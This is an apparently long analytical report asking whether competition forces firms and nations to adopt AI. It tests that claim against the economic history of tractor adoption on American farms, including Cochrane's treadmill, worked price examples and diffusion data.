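# Does competition force the adoption of AI? The evidence from tractors and farm mechanization

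## The claim that no one can refuse, and the tractor as its test

Many people in firms and governments believe that they will have to use artificial intelligence whatever they think of its safety. They argue that rivals who use it will produce more cheaply or fight more effectively, and that anyone who holds back will lose customers, money or power to those rivals. If competition really leaves no choice, there is little point in asking a company to wait for better safety testing, and little sense in blaming it for refusing.

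People who argue this way sometimes cite the tractor as an example, saying that the last farmer to buy one goes broke. American farmers replaced horses and hand labor with tractors and harvesting machines mostly between 1910 and 1970, and economists have studied the change closely enough to check what happened to farmers who bought late or never.

In this report, adoption is one producer's decision to use a technology, and diffusion is the spread of a technology through an industry or economy. According to Stokey's *Technology diffusion* (2021), new technologies are important because they spread across users, uses and regions. A non-adopter is a producer who could use the technology but does not.

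### The argument from Mechanize

The most forthright version comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. Their evidence is that inventors working independently keep arriving at the same device. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886, on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Societies without contact also converge. When Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials.

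Simultaneous invention shows that somebody will probably invent a thing, but it is little evidence that everybody must then use it. Later in the essay, Barnett and his co-authors consider the obvious cases of refusal. Countries have stopped human cloning, and the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. They argue that nuclear power has substitutes that work about as well for nearly the same price, and that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an edge. Many countries built nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, despite international efforts to stop the spread. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the attempt collapsed within five years. The essay concludes that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages".

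In its strongest form, the claim is that no one with competitors can forgo a technology that soon gives its users a large advantage and has no good substitute. On this view, AI qualifies because a machine can in principle perform any task. A nation that declines it would quickly fall far behind, and companies that do not see full automation coming would struggle or have to adapt.

That claim is much narrower than the metaphor of the stream and the valley suggests. Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, and a delay might be most of what someone worried about safety wants. The historical cases also mostly concern whether the world ends up with a technology at all. Nuclear weapons exist, but most countries do not have them and have survived without them. *AI and the Economy* (2026) makes the same argument about firms more carefully,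 claiming that businesses that depend on competing directly against a better and cheaper technology "often" lose market share and "may eventually" leave the market.

### Dafoe's mechanism, and how slowly it can work

The Mechanize essay gives many examples but little explanation of the mechanism behind them. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later worked on AI safety and governance at Google DeepMind, had proposed a mechanism in 2015, which he called military–economic adaptationism. Most historians and sociologists of technology had by then rejected technological determinism, the family of views on which technology follows its own logic and shapes society accordingly. They studied particular inventions closely and found people arguing, guessing and choosing. Dafoe thought they were right about individual cases, but he also saw trends over centuries that nobody seemed to have chosen,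 and he wanted to explain them.

In Dafoe's explanation, one group ignores a new technology, as it is free to do, while another adopts it and gains output or military strength. Both groups need resources, so they eventually compete, and the group that held back must adopt the technology or lose its resources to the other. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that runs a podcast, Dafoe recalled an old saying that technology merely opens a door. He replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

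Competition can usually force adoption without a bankruptcy or an invasion, because people see the danger coming and adapt early. Dafoe compares this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers find out that a wing is bad without crashing an airplane. The comparison also shows a risk, since a model of the future can be wrong. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the belief that AI will transform society is itself a source of pressure to move first. A firm could therefore adopt AI to avoid a loss it would never have suffered.

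Dafoe's main historical case is Japan. In his telling, the Tokugawa rulers gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them to stop making guns, and Japan went without them for roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and cannon. Within about 15 years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn everything it could about Western industry. Dafoe reads this as showing that Japan could refuse the technology only until outsiders decided to stop tolerating the refusal. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan was able to hold out that long largely because it was surrounded by sea.

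The case supports the theory, but it also shows that the theory predicts little about timing. The refusal lasted two centuries, or about eight generations. Dafoe's other example is milder. Britain kept local power plants, which suited its preference for local government, until the extra cost became too much around the Second World War. He also grants that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though he thinks it still has an effect. A theory like this may correctly predict where a civilization ends up and still be of little use to a business owner with a loan due in five years.

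### Drago's reply

Luke Drago has a stake in the opposite bet because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building AI models that each serve one person. His reply to Mechanize, *Technocalvinism*, takes its title from John Calvin's doctrine that God decides who will be saved before they are born. Barnett and his co-authors list the wheel among the inventions that separate civilizations all reached. Drago begins by pointing out that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport.

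He then accuses the essay of changing its thesis halfway through. It opens with technologies that appear almost spontaneously once the conditions are right, and ends with a claim about only those that give a decisive advantage. He objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because anyone can explain away a technology that people declined by saying it was not decisive enough. The objection is fair unless someone defines "quick" and "overwhelming" in advance. But the narrower thesis can be tested by picking a technology that plainly gave its users a large advantage and looking at what happened to the people who went without it.

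Drago's best counterexample is renewable energy. Governments and investors funded solar and wind power until it could compete. This is a serious problem for the Mechanize argument, which exempts technologies that have good substitutes, because it shows that people can sometimes create the substitute on purpose. It is weaker evidence that a single firm can hold out alone, since the effort took subsidies and a lot of capital. Dafoe is more doubtful about steering technology in general. He told 80,000 Hours that doing it deliberately requires someone to identify two workable paths and foresee where each one leads, and that both are hard.

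For AI, Drago puts his hopes in the few researchers who can advance the field, who could choose to build something else. He also hopes for what he calls countermarkets, meaning demand for tools that would help people keep up with automation. He worries that this demand could disappear if too many people lose their wages first, and he admits that he cannot guarantee any of this will work.

Drago also suspects that Mechanize calls the outcome inevitable because it is recruiting, and he argues that people who truly believed their cause was inevitable would not need to work for it. But Mechanize argues in its essay that people can choose only whether to hasten the outcome, and hiring engineers is a way to hasten it.

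### Four steps

Written out as a chain of causes, the claim that competition forces the adoption of AI has four steps:

1. When rivals adopt, the non-adopter's own income falls.
2. The loss is large enough, and comes soon enough, to force a decision.
3. The non-adopter has no protected way of staying out, such as a separate market, a subsidy, a legal barrier or income from elsewhere.
4. What competition forces on the producer includes unsafe use.

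Predicting only that AI will spread requires none of these steps. A technology can reach every producer in an industry because each of them likes it, so universal use alone doesn't show that anyone was forced to adopt it. The first step requires that adopters' gains become losses for non-adopters, not just that adopters grow richer. In farming this happens through the price of the crop, a process the economist Willard Cochrane called the technology treadmill. The Mechanize essay relies on the second step when it sets cloning aside as too slow, and the sea around Japan is an example of the protection that the third step rules out.

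The fourth step matters most in arguments about safety, and people often overlook it. A firm can adopt AI and keep human oversight, meaning that people check or approve what the system does, or can stop it. Competition might force the firm to adopt AI without forcing it to give up oversight, but there are reasons to fear it would do both. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and many of the possible harms fall on third parties, which economists call an externality. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who lagged in a simulated race leaned more toward the unsafe option. That was a game, however, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists several factors that can change the outcome in real markets, including legal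 liability and the commercial value of a reliable product.

### What "no choice" can mean

People who say they have no choice may mean that refusing is less profitable. A farmer who keeps his horses and earns a tenth less than his neighbor still has a choice. Others may mean that refusing would put them out of business, as when a farmer cannot cover his costs and the bank sells his farm. Or they may mean that refusing is illegal or impossible, because a law requires the new method or nobody sells what the old one needs.

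Writers on AI switch between these meanings without saying so. When Barnett and colleagues write that companies will struggle or have to adapt, struggling could mean losing a few points of profit, and having to adapt could mean adapting to survive. Dafoe's theory is about survival. *AI and the Economy* mentions both losing market share, which may only lower a company's income, and leaving the market, which ends the business. Lower income can also lead to failure over time, since a farm that earns a little less every year may eventually run out of savings.

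Drago insists that incentives never excuse a harmful decision. Most people would probably excuse an owner somewhat for making one to avoid ruin, but very little for making one to avoid a smaller profit.

### The farm case

A tractor is an engine on wheels that pulls farm implements and can also drive them. It mostly replaced animals. American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, or three or four per farm on average, according to White (2008), in *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. They pulled the plows, planters and mowers, while people picked corn and cotton by hand. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that feeding the animals took the output of roughly 22 percent of all harvested cropland. The first gasoline tractors, on sale from 1902, weighed ten tons or more. Smaller and cheaper models followed, including one in the mid-1920s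 that could work between rows of growing crops. By 1960 only about 3 million horses and mules remained. The mechanical cotton picker spread across the South after the Second World War, and by 1970 most of the region's rural labor force had gone, according to Heinicke and Grove, in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*.

Economists have kept returning to the tractor partly because its economic effect was so large. White estimates that the United States would have been almost ten percent poorer in 1955 without it, and Steckel and White argue that studying single innovations like this one can teach economists a good deal about growth. Economists are also drawn to the tractor because farmers took decades to adopt it, although simple theory predicts that businesses will take up a profitable machine more or less at once. Manuelli and Seshadri (2014), in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, call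 the tractor "a well known case of slow diffusion" and try to show that the delay made economic sense.

Farming also suits the question because most farmers are price takers, producers too small to influence the price at which they sell. A wheat farmer cannot charge extra for wheat grown with horses if buyers see no difference. This makes farming a favorable case for the claim that competition forces adoption, so if a step in the argument fails on farms, that should raise doubts about it elsewhere. Even if the step holds on farms, it may still fail for a firm that has loyal customers and sets its own prices. The farm evidence also cannot test the military half of Dafoe's theory, because no farmer faced a military threat from a neighbor's tractor like the one Japan faced from Perry's ships.

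### Farmers and tractor makers

Tractor makers and the farmers who bought tractors faced different kinds of competition. AI has the same division between developers, who build models, and deployers, who use them in their own work or products. A law firm that drafts contracts with a model it pays for is a deployer, in a position something like the farmer's. Some companies are both, such as Google, which builds the Gemini models through Google DeepMind and uses them in its products.

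White recounts that hundreds of firms made or sold tractors in the first two decades of the century, but seven dominated the industry by the early 1930s. Firms that large watch each other and can move the market. In 1922 Ford cut the price of its Fordson tractor from $625 to $395, and International Harvester was the only large competitor to match the cut. The rivalry also pushed Harvester to improve its machines. Ford had sold more tractors than anyone else that decade, but it left the business in 1928 because it wanted the production lines for a new car, and farmers bought from the other makers.

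So the record of farms that did without tractors is evidence about deployers, but much weaker evidence about developers, whose position is closer to that of Ford and Harvester. One farmer's refusal did not change what other farmers could buy. When a developer practices deployment restraint, by delaying, limiting or refusing the release of a system it already has, it withholds that system from all its customers at once, at least until a rival sells them something similar.

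## How a rival's adoption becomes a loss for those who refuse

A farmer who keeps his horses while his neighbors buy tractors can still plow and harvest as before, so it isn't obvious why he should end up poorer. The standard explanation is the technology treadmill, which Willard Cochrane set out in his 1958 book *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality*. President Kennedy chose Cochrane as his chief agricultural economist because Kennedy had read the book, according to Levins (2001), *An Essay on Farm Income*.

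### Cochrane's treadmill

In Cochrane's account, the first farmers to use a new method profit from it because their costs fall while the price of the crop stays the same. Their neighbors notice the extra income and copy them. The adopters also grow more, which eventually lowers the price for every farmer, including those whose costs have not changed. Cochrane called the lower price "a burr under the saddle of followers". The average farmer now has to adopt the method just to get back the income he had before, and the process starts again with the next invention.

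Godden (1986), in *Agricultural Product Prices and Farm Technological Change*, lists the four conditions on which the argument depends:

1. New technologies keep becoming available to farms.
2. Farmers are price takers, so cutting costs is the only way to earn more, or to go on earning the same when the price drops.
3. Demand for farm products is inelastic, meaning that a lower price persuades people to buy only a little more.
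4. New technology raises supply faster than population, incomes and exports raise demand.

The second condition explains why farmers bring the lower price on themselves. One farmer's extra wheat is too little to move the market. Each farmer therefore always has a reason to cut costs or raise yields, as CAPI's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) points out. The price drops only because thousands of them do so.

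The third condition, how strongly demand responds to price, determines how far the price drops. Economists measure this response by the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity buyers want when the price changes by one percent. Demand is inelastic when that number lies between 0 and -1. Demand for flour is an example, because people who already have enough bread don't eat twice as much when flour is cheap.

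### An invented example

Suppose many thousands of farms each grow 1,000 bushels of wheat a year with horses. Each farm spends $0.90 per bushel and sells it for $1.00. A tractor cuts the cost to $0.70 and lets a farm sell 10 percent more, partly because land that fed the horses can now grow wheat for sale. Demand has an elasticity of -0.5, so each extra 1 percent of wheat on the market lowers the price by about 2 percent.

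When half the farms have tractors, total output is up 5 percent and the price is down 10 percent, to $0.90. When nearly all do, output is up 10 percent and the price is down 20 percent, to $0.80. The last two rows of the table repeat the calculation with an elasticity of -5.

| Elasticity | Farms with tractors | Price | Horse farm, margin per bushel | Horse farm, yearly profit | Tractor farm, margin per bushel | Tractor farm, yearly profit |
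|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -0.5 | only the first | $1.00 | $0.10 | $100 | $0.30 | $330 |
| -0.5 | half | $0.90 | $0.00 | $0 | $0.20 | $220 |
| -0.5 | nearly all | $0.80 | -$0.10 | -$100 | $0.10 | $110 |
| -5 | half | $0.99 | $0.09 | $90 | $0.29 | $319 |
| -5 | nearly all | $0.98 | $0.08 | $80 | $0.28 | $308 |

The arithmetic uses a straight-line approximation, which somewhat exaggerates large changes. If the elasticity stays at -0.5, the price falls to about $0.91 and then $0.83, and the last horse farm still loses money.

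With inelastic demand, the horse farmer goes from a profit of $100 to a loss of $100 without changing anything he does. Most of the benefit of tractors ends up with the people who buy wheat. The first farmers to adopt make $330 each, but once everyone has a tractor, each makes $110, hardly more than they all made with horses.

With an elasticity of -5, a small drop in price is enough to get buyers to take the extra wheat, so the horse farmer keeps $80 of his $100. He earns far less than his neighbors, but he can carry on. Growing demand also protects him. If buyers want 10 percent more wheat by the time every farm has a tractor, the price stays at $1.00 and he loses nothing.

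With these costs and yields, universal adoption makes the horse farm lose money only if the elasticity is closer to zero than -1. The harm comes entirely from the adopters' extra output, which lowers the price. If tractors made wheat cheaper to grow but nobody grew more of it, the price and the horse farmer's income would stay the same, while his neighbors' profits would rise.

Even a loss of $100 might not close the farm. Suppose $0.15 of the $0.90 is a wage the farmer counts for his family's work. At a price of $0.80, he still takes in $0.05 a bushel more than he pays out, and he can continue by living on less. Farm families often cope with losses this way. *Net Farm Income, Market Prices and Agricultural Productivity Growth* (Cahill 2007) builds accounts for the United States in which the operator and unpaid family members receive whatever is left after the farm has paid for everything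 else.

### Tempted or forced

The example also distinguishes two pressures that Cochrane's account combines, the prospect of higher profit and the threat of losses. Buying a tractor raises a farm's yearly profit by $230 when no other farm has one, by $220 when half do, and by $210 when nearly all do, so the falling crop price makes the tractor slightly less rewarding. But it also makes refusing harder to sustain. A farmer who refuses at the start gives up $230 but still earns $100 a year, so he is tempted to adopt but not forced to. Once nearly all the other farms have tractors, refusing means giving up $210 and losing $100 a year, and when his savings run out he has to adopt or quit.

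Godden, an economist at the New South Wales Department of Agriculture, based his critique of the treadmill on the first of these facts. A farm that tries to maximize its profit invests more in new technology when the price of its crop is high. Consistent with this, Zvi Griliches had found that farmers adopted hybrid corn faster where it raised yields more. On this reasoning, a falling crop price should slow adoption, whereas in Cochrane's account it speeds adoption.

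Godden also thought that Cochrane was unclear about what farmers want. Cochrane's early adopters seek profit, while the followers seem content to protect the income they have. Cochrane also treats new technology as free to adopt. Suppose switching to a tractor costs $215 a year for the first few years, in loan payments and time spent learning. An early adopter covers this easily while wheat sells for $1.00. By the time three quarters of the farms have tractors, wheat sells for $0.85, and a farmer still using horses loses $50 a year. If he buys a tractor, he also loses $50 a year until he has paid off the loan, so he needs savings or a lender willing to wait for repayment.

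Cochrane himself wrote that low prices would eventually weaken farmers' finances so much that adoption would stall. Godden replied that it might stall only among the late adopters, whose farms the early adopters would absorb. The pace of change would then depend on the early adopters, who respond to profit.

Godden's most important objection is that Cochrane assumed almost every other price stayed constant. In Britain between 1950 and 1970, crop prices fell, but the price of farm machinery, adjusted for quality, fell further. Wages and land prices rose sharply relative to crop prices. A British farmer therefore had good reason to replace workers with machines even if none of his neighbors did. Godden thinks that radio, better transport and public advisers also made it much easier to learn about new methods, though he admits there is little data on this.

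He is probably right that input prices explain the spread of machines better than falling crop prices do. But the first half of the treadmill argument still holds, because adopters' extra output lowers the price when demand is inelastic, and the lower price hurts farmers who haven't adopted. Even if every farmer in the invented example maximized profit perfectly, the last horse farm would still lose $100.

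Godden's objection makes the historical evidence harder to interpret. Rising wages reduce the profits of a farm that relies on hand labor, whether or not its neighbors own tractors. If such farms did badly, their neighbors' tractors may have been only part of the reason.

### The harsher version, and the price of land

Cochrane returned to his treadmill argument in a 1996 article with Levins, which Blank (2018) quotes in *The Profit Problem of American Agriculture*. In 1958 he had argued that the average farmer had to adopt new technology to protect his income, or "to stay even with the world". In the 1996 version, farmers must adopt it to keep their businesses "if they are to survive at all", and the laggards disappear and leave room for their neighbors to expand.

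Cochrane had also changed his mind about who ends up with the gains. At first he thought consumers got them through cheaper food, but he later concluded that if the government held crop prices up, farmers would bid up the price of land. Levins illustrates this with an acre of corn that brings in $300 and costs $200 to grow, leaving $100 for the farmer and the landlord to divide. One farmer offers $10 in rent, another offers $20, and the bidding continues until someone agrees to pay $80 in rent and keep $20.

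Non-adopters can also lose by being outbid for land, even where demand is elastic or a quota stops the crop price from falling. In the invented example with an elasticity of -5, the tractor farmer makes $308 and the horse farmer $80, so the tractor farmer can offer far more for the same field. A horse farmer who owns his land avoids this problem and may even gain by renting it out. Levins wrote that tenants worked more than 40 percent of American farmland and almost 60 percent of Iowa's.

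But rents don't always rise. In *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure*, Teigen constructed cases where the crop price fell so far that land became cheaper too.

### Looking for the treadmill in the evidence

In 1988 Teigen, an economist at the US Department of Agriculture, simulated the whole treadmill. The simulation begins with 100 identical farms that each sell 1,000 units at $1.00 and earn $630 in profit. Demand has an elasticity of -0.4. Then a technology that needs less labor and more fertilizer becomes available, and farms switch, enter or leave depending on their profits.

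At first the technology attracts new farms, and the total rises to 107. The price then falls to $0.52 before recovering to about $0.66. Only 68 farms remain at the end, producing 14 percent more than the original 100 did. Each makes about $600, slightly less than before. Seven farms adopt the technology and leave anyway. When Teigen raises the elasticity to -1.1, the price falls less and more farms stay.

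The simulation shows only that Cochrane's story is consistent, not that it is true. Teigen had to assume many of the numbers, and he warns readers to treat the results as illustrations. He also assumed that farmers quit when their profit drops below $600, which represents the income they could earn elsewhere. This threshold largely determines what the survivors earn. When farmers can get good jobs in town, they leave earlier, and the price recovers sooner for those who stay.

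The record fits only part of Cochrane's account. Alston (2017), in *Reflections on Agricultural R&D, Productivity, and the Data Constraint*, reports that American farm output rose by 169 percent between 1949 and 2007, while farms' total use of land, labor and other inputs fell slightly. Cahill reports that total farm income, after inflation, fell by about $2.2 billion a year between 1948 and 2002, and that 3.4 million farms disappeared. These figures seem to fit Cochrane's treadmill. But Gardner (2006), in *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, found that the farms remaining in 2000 were far richer than farms had ever been, even though the real price of farm products had halved over the century. Cochrane had predicted that all farmers would end up back where they started, but the survivors did much better, partly because there were so few of them to share the income.

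Some later work gives a better outlook for farmers in general. Dewbre, Lenaerts and colleagues simulated a 10 percent improvement in productivity for maize and dry beans in Mexico in *Understanding the Impact of Agricultural Productivity on Farm Income*. They ran the model 1,000 times with different plausible assumptions, and farm income rose on average for both crops. The result was fairly sensitive to how much imports respond to the local price. That makes sense, because farmers who can displace imports can sell more without pushing the price down much.

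None of these figures directly measures what happens to a farmer who refuses to adopt, because they give incomes for whole groups of farmers, and a group can gain while its non-adopters lose. A direct test is hard to design because wheat from different counties sells in the same market. A lower price would hurt horse farmers about equally whether their county had many tractors or few, so comparing those counties would miss the loss. In 2017, Alston still called it a contentious question whether farmers benefit from public agricultural research.

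Not every late adopter had refused the technology. Hutchins and De Marinis (2025), in *King and Cochrane*, use the treadmill to help explain why Black farmers fell from 14 percent of American farm operators in 1920 to 4 percent in 1969. They point to discrimination in policies on land, education and financial assistance. The lower crop price hurts a farmer who can't get a loan for a tractor as much as one who doesn't want a tractor.

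### Can everyone agree to refuse?

Levins blames the treadmill on farmers competing with one another. He wants them to decide together whether a technology is good for them before any of them uses it.

In the invented example, with an elasticity of -0.5, universal adoption leaves each farm with $110 instead of $100, so farmers would gain nothing by agreeing to keep their horses. With Teigen's elasticity of -0.4, the price falls to $0.75 and each tractor farm makes only $55, so all the farmers would be better off if nobody had bought a tractor. Yet each farmer still does better by buying one, whether or not the others do. Game theorists call such a choice a dominant strategy.

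An agreement among farmers to refuse tractors would be fragile, because the first to break it would gain $230 a year. Buyers would also pay $1.00 for wheat that they could have had for $0.75, so the agreement would not obviously be good for society.

The case for joint action is stronger when a technology harms outsiders. Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, a chapter from an international assessment of agricultural science, argues that the treadmill encourages farmers to push social and environmental costs onto others. If polluting a river saves $0.05 a bushel, a farmer who can't set the price and has no profit margin left will find it hard to be the only one who doesn't pollute.

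### When a rival's AI helps those without it

In *AI Adoption in a Competitive Market* (2022), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, asks whether AI works like the tractor. He accepts that a technology that cuts costs usually hurts the firms that do without it. But he argues that AI is essentially a tool for making predictions, and that better predictions can help the firms that don't adopt it.

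His model has many small, identical firms selling the same product, which they can't store. Each has to hire its workers before it sees how strong demand is, and it can't change its buildings and equipment for the time being. A firm without AI hires for an average day. A firm with AI knows what demand will be, so it hires more people before a good day and fewer before a bad one.

The firm with AI always earns more before paying for the AI, but it may produce either more or less on average. If it produces more, the average price falls and firms without AI lose, as in Cochrane's treadmill. If it produces less, the average price rises and firms without AI gain.

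Which of these happens depends on how much labor contributes to production. Gans assumes that output equals $L^{\alpha}K^{1-\alpha}$, where $L$ is labor, $K$ is capital and $\alpha$ is labor's share. A firm that can foresee the price $P$ then chooses an output proportional to $P^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$. The exponent is 2 if labor's share is two thirds, and one half if it is one third.

In a hypothetical market with extreme price swings, the price is 1 on bad days and 9 on good days, equally often. A firm without AI plans for the average price of 5, while a firm with AI adjusts its output to each day's price. If output equals the price raised to an exponent of 2, the firm without AI produces 25 units, and the firm with AI produces 1 on bad days and 81 on good ones, or 41 on average. With an exponent of one half, the firm without AI produces about 2.24 units, and the firm with AI produces 1 or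 3, or 2 on average. The lower exponent applies where production depends mostly on equipment. Extra workers there soon have too little equipment to work with, so the firm can cut back on a bad day more easily than it can expand on a good one.

A rival's AI hurts non-adopters when labor's share is above one half and helps them when it is below. At exactly one half, it has no effect on them. When strong and weak demand are equally likely, Gans's formulas for this case give a firm without AI a profit of 0.25, however many others adopt. The first adopter makes 0.3125, or 25 percent more. When every firm has adopted, each makes about 0.278, only 11 percent more than it would without AI. The advantage shrinks because adopters produce more when the price is high and less when it is low, which evens out the price swings that made forecasts valuable.

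If AI costs each firm 0.04 in this example, half of them buy it and the rest don't. Both groups end up with a profit of 0.25, so the adopters were tempted to buy AI but not forced to.

Firms without AI may also learn part of the forecast from wages. When adopters hire heavily before a good day, wages rise, and anyone who sees the rise can guess that a good day is coming. This further weakens the reason to pay for AI.

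But the protection lasts only until firms can change their equipment and new firms can enter. Gans finds that the average price then ends up lower with AI than without it, whatever labor's share. A firm that only just covered its costs before AI would lose money without it, at least if AI is as cheap as this part of his model assumes. How long the firm could keep operating without AI would depend on how quickly rivals could build new capacity.

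The model also covers a narrow use of AI. It fits a lettuce grower who must hire pickers before knowing the week's price, but not a company that uses AI to write software or answer customers' questions, because that mainly replaces labor and lowers the cost of each unit. Gans's starting rule applies to such uses, and non-adopters lose as the price falls. He also concludes that competition will drive adoption harder when AI affects more of what a firm does. AI in 2026 affects much more than demand forecasts, so his exception probably covers a shrinking part of the economy.

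### Which users of AI are on a treadmill

Farming still fits Cochrane's conditions best, even when farmers use AI. A grower with an AI-guided sprayer sells the same wheat at the same price as other growers.

Outside farming, the nearest match is probably freelancers who sell standard work, such as transcripts, simple translations and product descriptions, through online marketplaces. Each seller is small, buyers can barely tell one seller's work from another's, and AI lets each seller produce far more. Demand responds to price differently in each trade. A court needs only one transcript of a hearing however cheap transcripts become, so a transcriber who works without AI is in much the same position as the horse farmer when the elasticity of demand is -0.5. Demand for translation may be more elastic, because a shop that used to translate only its best-selling pages may translate its whole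 website when the price drops. Translators who work without AI would then lose less.

Other industries meet some of the conditions. The law largely determines how many tax returns people file, so demand for tax preparation is inelastic, but clients will often pay a little extra to stay with an accountant they trust. Demand for software is probably much more elastic, since most companies can think of programs they would order if programs were cheap. These are rough judgments, and demand could be weaker than expected if layoffs leave customers with less to spend.

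Law firms, banks and most software companies set their own prices, so the strict form of the treadmill doesn't apply to them. They can still lose from a rival's adoption if the rival charges less and takes their customers. Elastic demand protects the wheat farmer but may do little for a law firm, because the rival can take all the new business that low fees attract. A farmer who kept his horses could still sell his whole crop at the going price, but a firm that keeps its old fees while a rival halves them may find no buyers unless its clients have some reason to stay.

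## Why the tractor took forty years, and how fast AI is spreading

Competition pressures a non-adopter only as fast as rivals adopt. If the price of wheat falls over thirty years, a farmer with horses has time to save for a tractor or retire, but if it falls as far in three, he may go broke first. American farmers took about forty years to go from almost no tractors to a tractor on most farms. The reasons for the delay help show whether AI will put pressure on firms sooner.

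### Two ways to count tractors

Olmstead and Rhode compiled the record mainly from the farm census. Draft power here means the capacity of animals or engines to pull farm implements.

| Year | Farms with a tractor | Tractors' share of draft power |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| 1930 | 13.5% | 40.0% |
| 1940 | 23.1% | 64.8% |
| 1950 | 46.9% | 87.7% |
| 1959 (farms), 1960 (power) | 72.3% | 96.6% |

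In 1940 fewer than one farm in four had a tractor, yet tractors supplied almost two thirds of the country's draft power. One reason is that a tractor is much stronger than a horse. By 1960 the average tractor had roughly 19 horsepower, while a horse or mule had about one. Another reason is that large farms bought tractors first, and the share of farms with tractors counts every farm equally, regardless of size. In 1940 more than three quarters of farms with a yearly output of $6,000 to $10,000 had a tractor.

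Neither column measures how much work tractors did. The power figures count a tractor in full even if it sat idle for most of the year. The farm figures leave out farmers who hired someone else's tractor, and hiring was common early on. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40 percent of tractors did some paid work on other farms. About a quarter of farms in 1940 had neither a tractor nor draft animals, and many of them probably relied on contractors.

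Most farmers who bought a tractor kept some horses or mules. In 1940, 18.6 percent of farms had both a tractor and draft animals, and only 4.5 percent had a tractor and no draft animals. Sentiment was part of the reason. Of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms that year, only 6 percent went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. But Olmstead and Rhode think most farmers kept their animals because tractors still couldn't do every job.

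### A machine for some of the work

Steam engines had already failed to replace horses on farms. *What steam power and generative AI have in common* recounts that inventors developed steam engines for plowing in the 1830s, but American manufacturers were still selling only a few thousand steam tractors a year in 1900. The machines were heavy, dangerous and too expensive for a small farm. A steam-powered thresher saved a farmer little because he still needed animals to pull it.

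The Fordson, Ford's small gasoline tractor of 1917, was far from the general-purpose machine that the same essay describes. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, shows that it could plow and pull a grain harvester but sat too low to drive through growing corn without wrecking the crop. He cites a 1922 study which found that tractors of this type could do 77 percent of the field operations in raising common grains, but only 38 percent in row crops such as corn. A corn farmer still needed four to six horses for the jobs his tractor couldn't do, and since five or six horses could run the whole farm, the tractor would have replaced hardly any of them.

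International Harvester began selling the Farmall in 1925. It stood higher off the ground than earlier tractors, and farmers could adjust the width between its wheels to fit their rows. It also had a power take-off, a shaft that lets the engine drive a towed machine. In 1932 Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tires, which made tractors useful for hauling, another job horses had done. Within six years, 95 percent of new American tractors had rubber tires.

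Gross tests whether this widening range of jobs explains the timing by comparing about 1,000 Midwestern counties. Soil and climate largely determine whether a county grows wheat or corn, so the comparison is fairly close to an experiment. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of farmland in wheat, while the share in corn made no difference. A county with 30 percent of its land in wheat gained about 12 points more than a similar county with none. In the 1930s, once tractors could work between the rows, the pattern reversed and the corn counties caught up. These results hold when Gross accounts for farm size, debts, interest rates and distance from dealers.

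Another explanation is that farmers couldn't borrow. The historian Sally Clarke estimated that only about half of the Corn Belt farms large enough to gain from a tractor had one in 1929, and she partly blamed a lack of credit. Gross replies that wheat farmers in the Dakotas were buying tractors while mortgage foreclosure rates there were near 50 percent. About 80 percent of Midwestern farms had an automobile by 1930, but only 25 percent had a tractor. Lack of credit must have stopped some farmers, but it doesn't explain why wheat farmers went first.

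If Gross is right, many of the farmers without tractors in the 1920s hadn't rejected a machine that would have been useful to them. A corn farmer in 1922, for example, had little use for a Fordson.

The timing also depended on decisions at International Harvester. Its executives voted in 1921 to stop funding the project that became the Farmall, a row-crop tractor, and the project survived only because the company's president had set money aside. Ford had no such project. Gross estimates that if early tractors had spread as quickly in corn country as in wheat country, 25.7 percent more Midwestern farms would have had one by 1930. Another firm would probably have built a row-crop tractor eventually, but even a five-year delay would have mattered to a farmer still using horses.

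### Low farm wages

Manuelli and Seshadri attribute the delay mainly to what farmers paid for labor. Horses need feeding and care every day, even when they do no work. Olmstead and Rhode cite a government estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving 940 million hours of field work a year and another 760 million hours of caring for animals. But labor was cheap for a long time. After inflation, farm wages hardly changed between 1910 and 1930, fell by half by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950.

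To test the idea, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model of a typical farmer who each year rents the most profitable mix of tractors, horses, workers and land. The work that tractors do, $z_k$, and the work that horses do, $z_h$, combine into total power $z$:

$$z=\left[\alpha z_k^{-\rho}+(1-\alpha)z_h^{-\rho}\right]^{-1/\rho}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the relative importance of tractors, and $\rho$ determines the elasticity of substitution, $1/(1+\rho)$, which measures how easily one kind of power can replace the other. They estimate $\rho$ at about -0.82, which gives an elasticity of roughly 5.5. If horse work becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to tractor work, farmers use about 5.5 percent more tractor work for each unit of horse work. They also estimate that farmers with tractors can replace labor with machinery more easily than farmers with horses can replace it with more horses, so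 higher wages hurt farmers with horses more.

They fed the model the actual prices of crops, horses and tractors from 1910 to 1960, along with wages, interest rates and running costs. They also estimated how much better tractors became, using the features and prices of almost every tractor model sold between 1919 and 1955. Their quality index more than doubles over the period.

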